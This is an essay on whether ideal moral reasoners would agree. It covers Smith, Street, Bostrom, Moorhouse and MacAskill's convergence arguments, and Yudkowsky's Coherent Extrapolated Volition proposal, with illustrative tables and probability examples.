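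The solution implies that if rational agents diverged, nobody would have a reason to do anything. Sobel finds this hard to believe. His preference for chocolate ice cream seems to give him a reason to choose it even if an equally rational person would prefer vanilla.

Smith answers that rational agents with different tastes could still converge on what to do given certain tastes. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a good wine bar. Sobel replies with Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it. Avoiding cruelty is an ideal, because he wants himself not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. For full convergence, rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and then share all their ideals,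 including personal ones such as always dressing fashionably.

People whose desires converge in Smith's sense might still fight. Two people who each want the larger slice of cake for themselves have converged, because they want the same kind of thing, so a world of perfectly rational egoists would pass his test. *Convergence and the agent's point of view* (2024) finds a related tension in Smith's view, since he says that ideal desires are the same for everyone but also that parents have special reasons to care for their own children. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's condition amounts to unanimity, which makes it vulnerable to Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal. On that reading, if one such criminal remained unmoved after reasoning perfectly, there would be no moral facts at all.

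Smith now thinks the book's answer was wrong and its approach cannot succeed. He still thinks morality binds every rational agent, but he tries to derive this from the nature of agents as beings that can know what the world is like and satisfy their desires in it. He says all reflective agents are subject to deontological requirements, although he states these in consequentialist form. He used to think his account was neutral between utilitarianism and deontology. If the new argument works, ideal reasoners who start out as utilitarians will have to change their minds, so utilitarians will probably look for a mistake in it.

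### Brains badly suited to philosophy

Moral realists have a simpler reason to expect agreement. If there are moral truths and good reasoning tends to find them, people who make fewer mistakes should disagree less, as they do in arithmetic.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom speculates that philosophy progresses slowly because the human cortex is unsuited to it, and that our most celebrated philosophers are "like dogs walking on their hind legs". If he is right, Kantians and utilitarians may still disagree after two centuries more because of the limits of human brains than because of the nature of ethics.

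Bostrom also pointed out that no ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, and inferred that most philosophers must be wrong. He gave this as a reason not to build any current theory into a superintelligent machine. The inference is sound if at most one of the theories can be true. But a relativist would say that Kantians and utilitarians could each be right by their own standards, so Bostrom is assuming part of what anti-realists dispute.

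It also does not follow that better reasoners would agree. Bostrom's speculation explains why philosophers have failed to find an answer, if there is one, but it gives no independent reason to think there is. So far, clever people have mostly added new theories.

### Street on starting values

The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that where moral reasoning ends up depends on the values a reasoner already has. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she argues that natural selection has heavily influenced what people value. If we had evolved more like lions, males might have felt strongly that they ought to kill offspring that were not their own. She adds that reflection does not remove this influence, because we can only assess some of our values by relying on other values.

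Street thinks this leaves the realist with two bad options. If natural selection had nothing to do with moral truth, it would have left our values near the truth only by a remarkable coincidence. The realist could instead say that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect moral truths. Street considers this a poor scientific explanation, since we can explain why people care about their children just by noting that such people left more descendants.

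On Street's own view, what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own values, together with the facts. Gibbard had imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula whose main aim is to make other people suffer. Street accepts that this Caligula is not making a mistake, an implication of her view that many people find appalling.

A realist can reply that our brains didn't evolve to do calculus either, yet we learned it. This is a good reply if moral reasoning can correct its starting points as thoroughly as mathematics can, but Street denies that it can. Her argument allows for agreement among humans, who share an evolutionary history, but suggests that intelligent creatures with a different history could reason just as well and reach other conclusions.

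### Reflection as a random walk

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill use "WAM-convergence" to mean that most people with power come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good and are significantly motivated to act on it. WAM stands for widespread, accurate and motivational.

WAM-convergence requires people to be motivated to do what's best, whatever that is. Suppose Alice wants to fight racism and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she would carry on even after learning that something else was better, she does not have this motivation.

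Moorhouse and MacAskill consider WAM-convergence unlikely. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill says he has been surprised by how many people, including some with fairly anti-realist views, expect something like it. They think even a single ruler of the whole world would have quite a good chance of bringing about a nearly ideal future.

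They compare reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot and walk 10 metres must still be close together, but they could be far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by 5 degrees, they are less than a metre apart after 10 metres and almost 9 miles apart after 100 miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so they may agree now only because they have not reflected enough to diverge.

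In a footnote, the Forethought essay models reflection as Brownian motion, the random movement of a speck of dust in water. The expected distance between two views then grows more slowly, in proportion to the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection makes it ten times as great.

This model assumes that nothing draws the views towards one place. To see how much that assumption matters, suppose views lie on a single scale, and each step of reflection moves a view randomly by a typical distance of 1. In a second version, each view also moves 10% of the way towards some fixed point at every step.

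| Steps | Typical gap between two views, no pull | Typical gap, 10% pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 14 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 3.2 |

Even a fairly weak pull stops the gap from growing. A realist can say that moral truth exerts the pull, but shared needs or shared reading could have the same effect. With two points of attraction instead of one, reasoners could end up in two groups. The walking analogy is therefore a good reason not to infer future agreement from present agreement, but it doesn't establish whether views will drift apart.

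### Convergence if realism is true, and if it is false

In a separate argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill say that people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs if moral realism is true. But the correct view would probably seem strange, even alien, and ask people to do things they don't want to do. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate people, they may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests, as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate them, people may learn the truth and ignore it.

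They accept that under strong forms of realism, reflection might create the motivation. Parfit would presumably have hoped so. The correct view also might not be alien. A realist who trusts common sense would expect it to be fairly familiar, although the impossibility results in population ethics suggest that any complete theory will contain some surprises.

If anti-realism is true, the main difficulty is getting people to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism, the view that the better outcome is roughly the one you prefer, or would prefer after some idealized reflection. This brings what you morally ought to do closer to what you want, but different people want different things. They argue that ethics has too many "free parameters" for people reflecting separately to set them all the same way. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about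 what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They are very unlikely to agree on all this just because they are both human.

Some commenters on the essay said that after reflection they would want other people, especially people like them, to get what they want too. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this desire would help, but they doubt that it would last, because that much reflection would enormously change both the commenters and the other people. They compare the hope to a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends forever.

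Their argument is persuasive about the target they chose, a future more than half as good as the best we could achieve. It is much weaker as an argument that ideal reasoners would disagree about right and wrong. The two utilitarians have failed to converge by this standard even though, unlike a Kantian and a utilitarian, they agree completely about the principle that makes acts right.

### What could prevent the reflection

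Advanced AI could greatly increase the amount of moral reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine each person running billions of simulations of herself, each of which thinks for millions of years. This should remove many factual mistakes and obvious logical errors, though people might not act on the results.

Most people would still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after ages of reflection, they would no longer see why their partner's interests should matter more than a stranger's. Others would accept reflection only within limits, as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook. Explaining the conclusions might not help much, because the arguments could be too far from what people now understand. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

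Billionaires' current giving provides little support for some people's hope that wealth will make up for weak motivation. The idea is that once people have everything they want for themselves, even a slight wish to do good could govern how they use the rest. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

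Moorhouse and MacAskill also list "blockers" that could prevent a good outcome even if people would have converged under good conditions. Humanity could go extinct, or competition could determine the future without anyone choosing it. False ideas that spread easily could crowd out true ones. Early decisions could become permanent before people had finished thinking. In each case, we would never find out where reflection would have led.

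### Choosing how to idealize

The usual definition of idealized reasoning leaves a lot open. For example, it doesn't settle how much weight simplicity should get relative to intuition, and someone's ideal self could accept or reject the total view in population ethics depending on that weight.

Moorhouse and MacAskill list other choices of this kind: how to resolve conflicts among one's preferences, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far from one's present values to let reflection go. A subjectivist already doubts objective correctness, so she has little reason to believe in an objectively correct procedure that everyone should use. If people instead choose the procedures they like, their different choices become another source of disagreement.

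A philosopher could guarantee agreement by counting people as rational only if they reach the approved conclusion, but then the agreement would be trivial, as Sobel points out. Even Smith's modest conditions require some judgment. He excludes depressed agents, so someone has to decide whether a person's gloom is an illness or an accurate response to the world.

We also cannot leave the choice of procedure to our ideal selves, because we need a procedure to work out what they would say. Yudkowsky (2004) recognized this problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed starting with people as they are now, asking what definition of wisdom they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, and then asking the resulting wiser selves the same question. He admitted that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones.

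### When idealized people still disagree

In the essay, written at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what a superintelligent AI should do. He proposed that it predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The AI would act on those wishes where they agree, so that its programmers would not impose their own moral principles.

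His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this, he would ask for box B, so giving him box A doesn't really help him. Harder questions take the prediction further from the actual Fred, and Yudkowsky describes three things that can go wrong:

- **Spread**: what Fred would want is unpredictable, perhaps because it depends on a choice he has not yet made.
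- **Muddle**: Fred's wishes contradict each other, so he would complain whatever he got.
- **Distance**: Fred's idealized wishes are so far from his present ones that he could not understand them even with an explanation.

The AI would weigh how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and clear preference of 10% of people could cancel a weak and muddled preference of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. Later in the essay he treats these rules as provisional, because requiring compromise might make a bad initial design too hard to replace.

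Where people's idealized wishes diverge, the AI should leave the options open and wait for humanity to decide. If the wishes do not cohere at all, the process should stop safely instead of forcing an answer. Yudkowsky expected some coherence because better information would remove many disagreements, and because people who love everyone want much the same thing, while Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things. He thought it quite unlikely that there is one grand moral theory for everyone to discover.

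He would allow the AI to try a few definitions of what humanity "wants" before giving up. For example, it could look more or less far ahead, or ask its questions in a different order. He deliberately kept this search small, which was wise. If the AI could try thousands of procedures until one produced agreement, the agreement might reflect the search more than it reflected humanity, much as critics suspected that Parfit had revised his three theories until they matched.

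Coherence would not make the result right either. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that 80% of idealized people would be selfish and vote to exclude the other 20%. He would let a "Last Judge" look at the outcome and switch the AI off, but not correct the outcome, since that would impose somebody's morality on everyone else. He also said the result would have no moral authority. The proposal is therefore a way to act on any agreement there is, but we could not use it to learn whether people have agreed on a truth.

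### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | What an observer would see | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on truth | Reasoners with very different starting points reach the same verdicts | Agreement for other reasons |
| Agreement for other reasons | The same verdicts, perhaps only among reasoners with similar origins | Agreement on truth |
| Agreement on ordinary cases only | The same verdicts on murder and theft, but different rankings of unusual futures | Full agreement, until someone has to make an unusual choice |
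| Lasting division | Stable groups that share all the facts and understand one another's arguments | Unfinished reflection |

The hardest outcomes to tell apart are agreement because the reasoners have found the truth and agreement for other reasons. Knowing how varied the reasoners were would help. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish three possibilities: hardly any beings with different preferences converge, humans converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs, or many humans, aliens and AIs all converge. They find the second less plausible than most people do, because shared human preferences seem too vague to settle so many details. Agreement between humans and aliens would be much better evidence of moral truth than agreement among humans, though an anti-realist could say that any beings who live together will need rules against killing and cheating.

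They also argue that we should act mainly as if broad convergence were possible, since our efforts could achieve more in that world. That may be sensible advice, but it doesn't make broad convergence any more likely.

People can want health and wealth for quite different ends, so they could agree on ordinary cases for a long time before anyone noticed the limits of their agreement. Lasting division might also be hard to notice if the groups made a bargain. In MacAskill's example, environmentalists keep the Earth as it is while utilitarians spread happiness to distant galaxies. An outsider who saw no quarrel could easily conclude that the two groups had the same values. Division would be more obvious if some groups tried to extract concessions by threatening to create what others hate. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider these threats one of the greatest dangers of such a future.

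Finally, suppose one vastly superior reasoner finished thinking about ethics and never changed its mind again. This would show that its views were stable under its own way of reasoning, but it would hardly help us tell which of the four outcomes we were in. We should expect about the same thing in all four, since lasting division would also consist of reasoners who had each settled on an answer.

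A second reasoner with different starting values would give us more evidence. For illustration, we can start with even odds between a world where good reasoners nearly always agree and one where each settles at random on one of five stable views. The second reasoner has a 95% chance of agreeing with the first in the convergent world and a 20% chance in the other, so agreement would raise the probability of the convergent world from 50% to about 83%. Disagreement would lower it to about 6%. A thousand copies of the first reasoner would add no evidence, because they would agree with it in either world.
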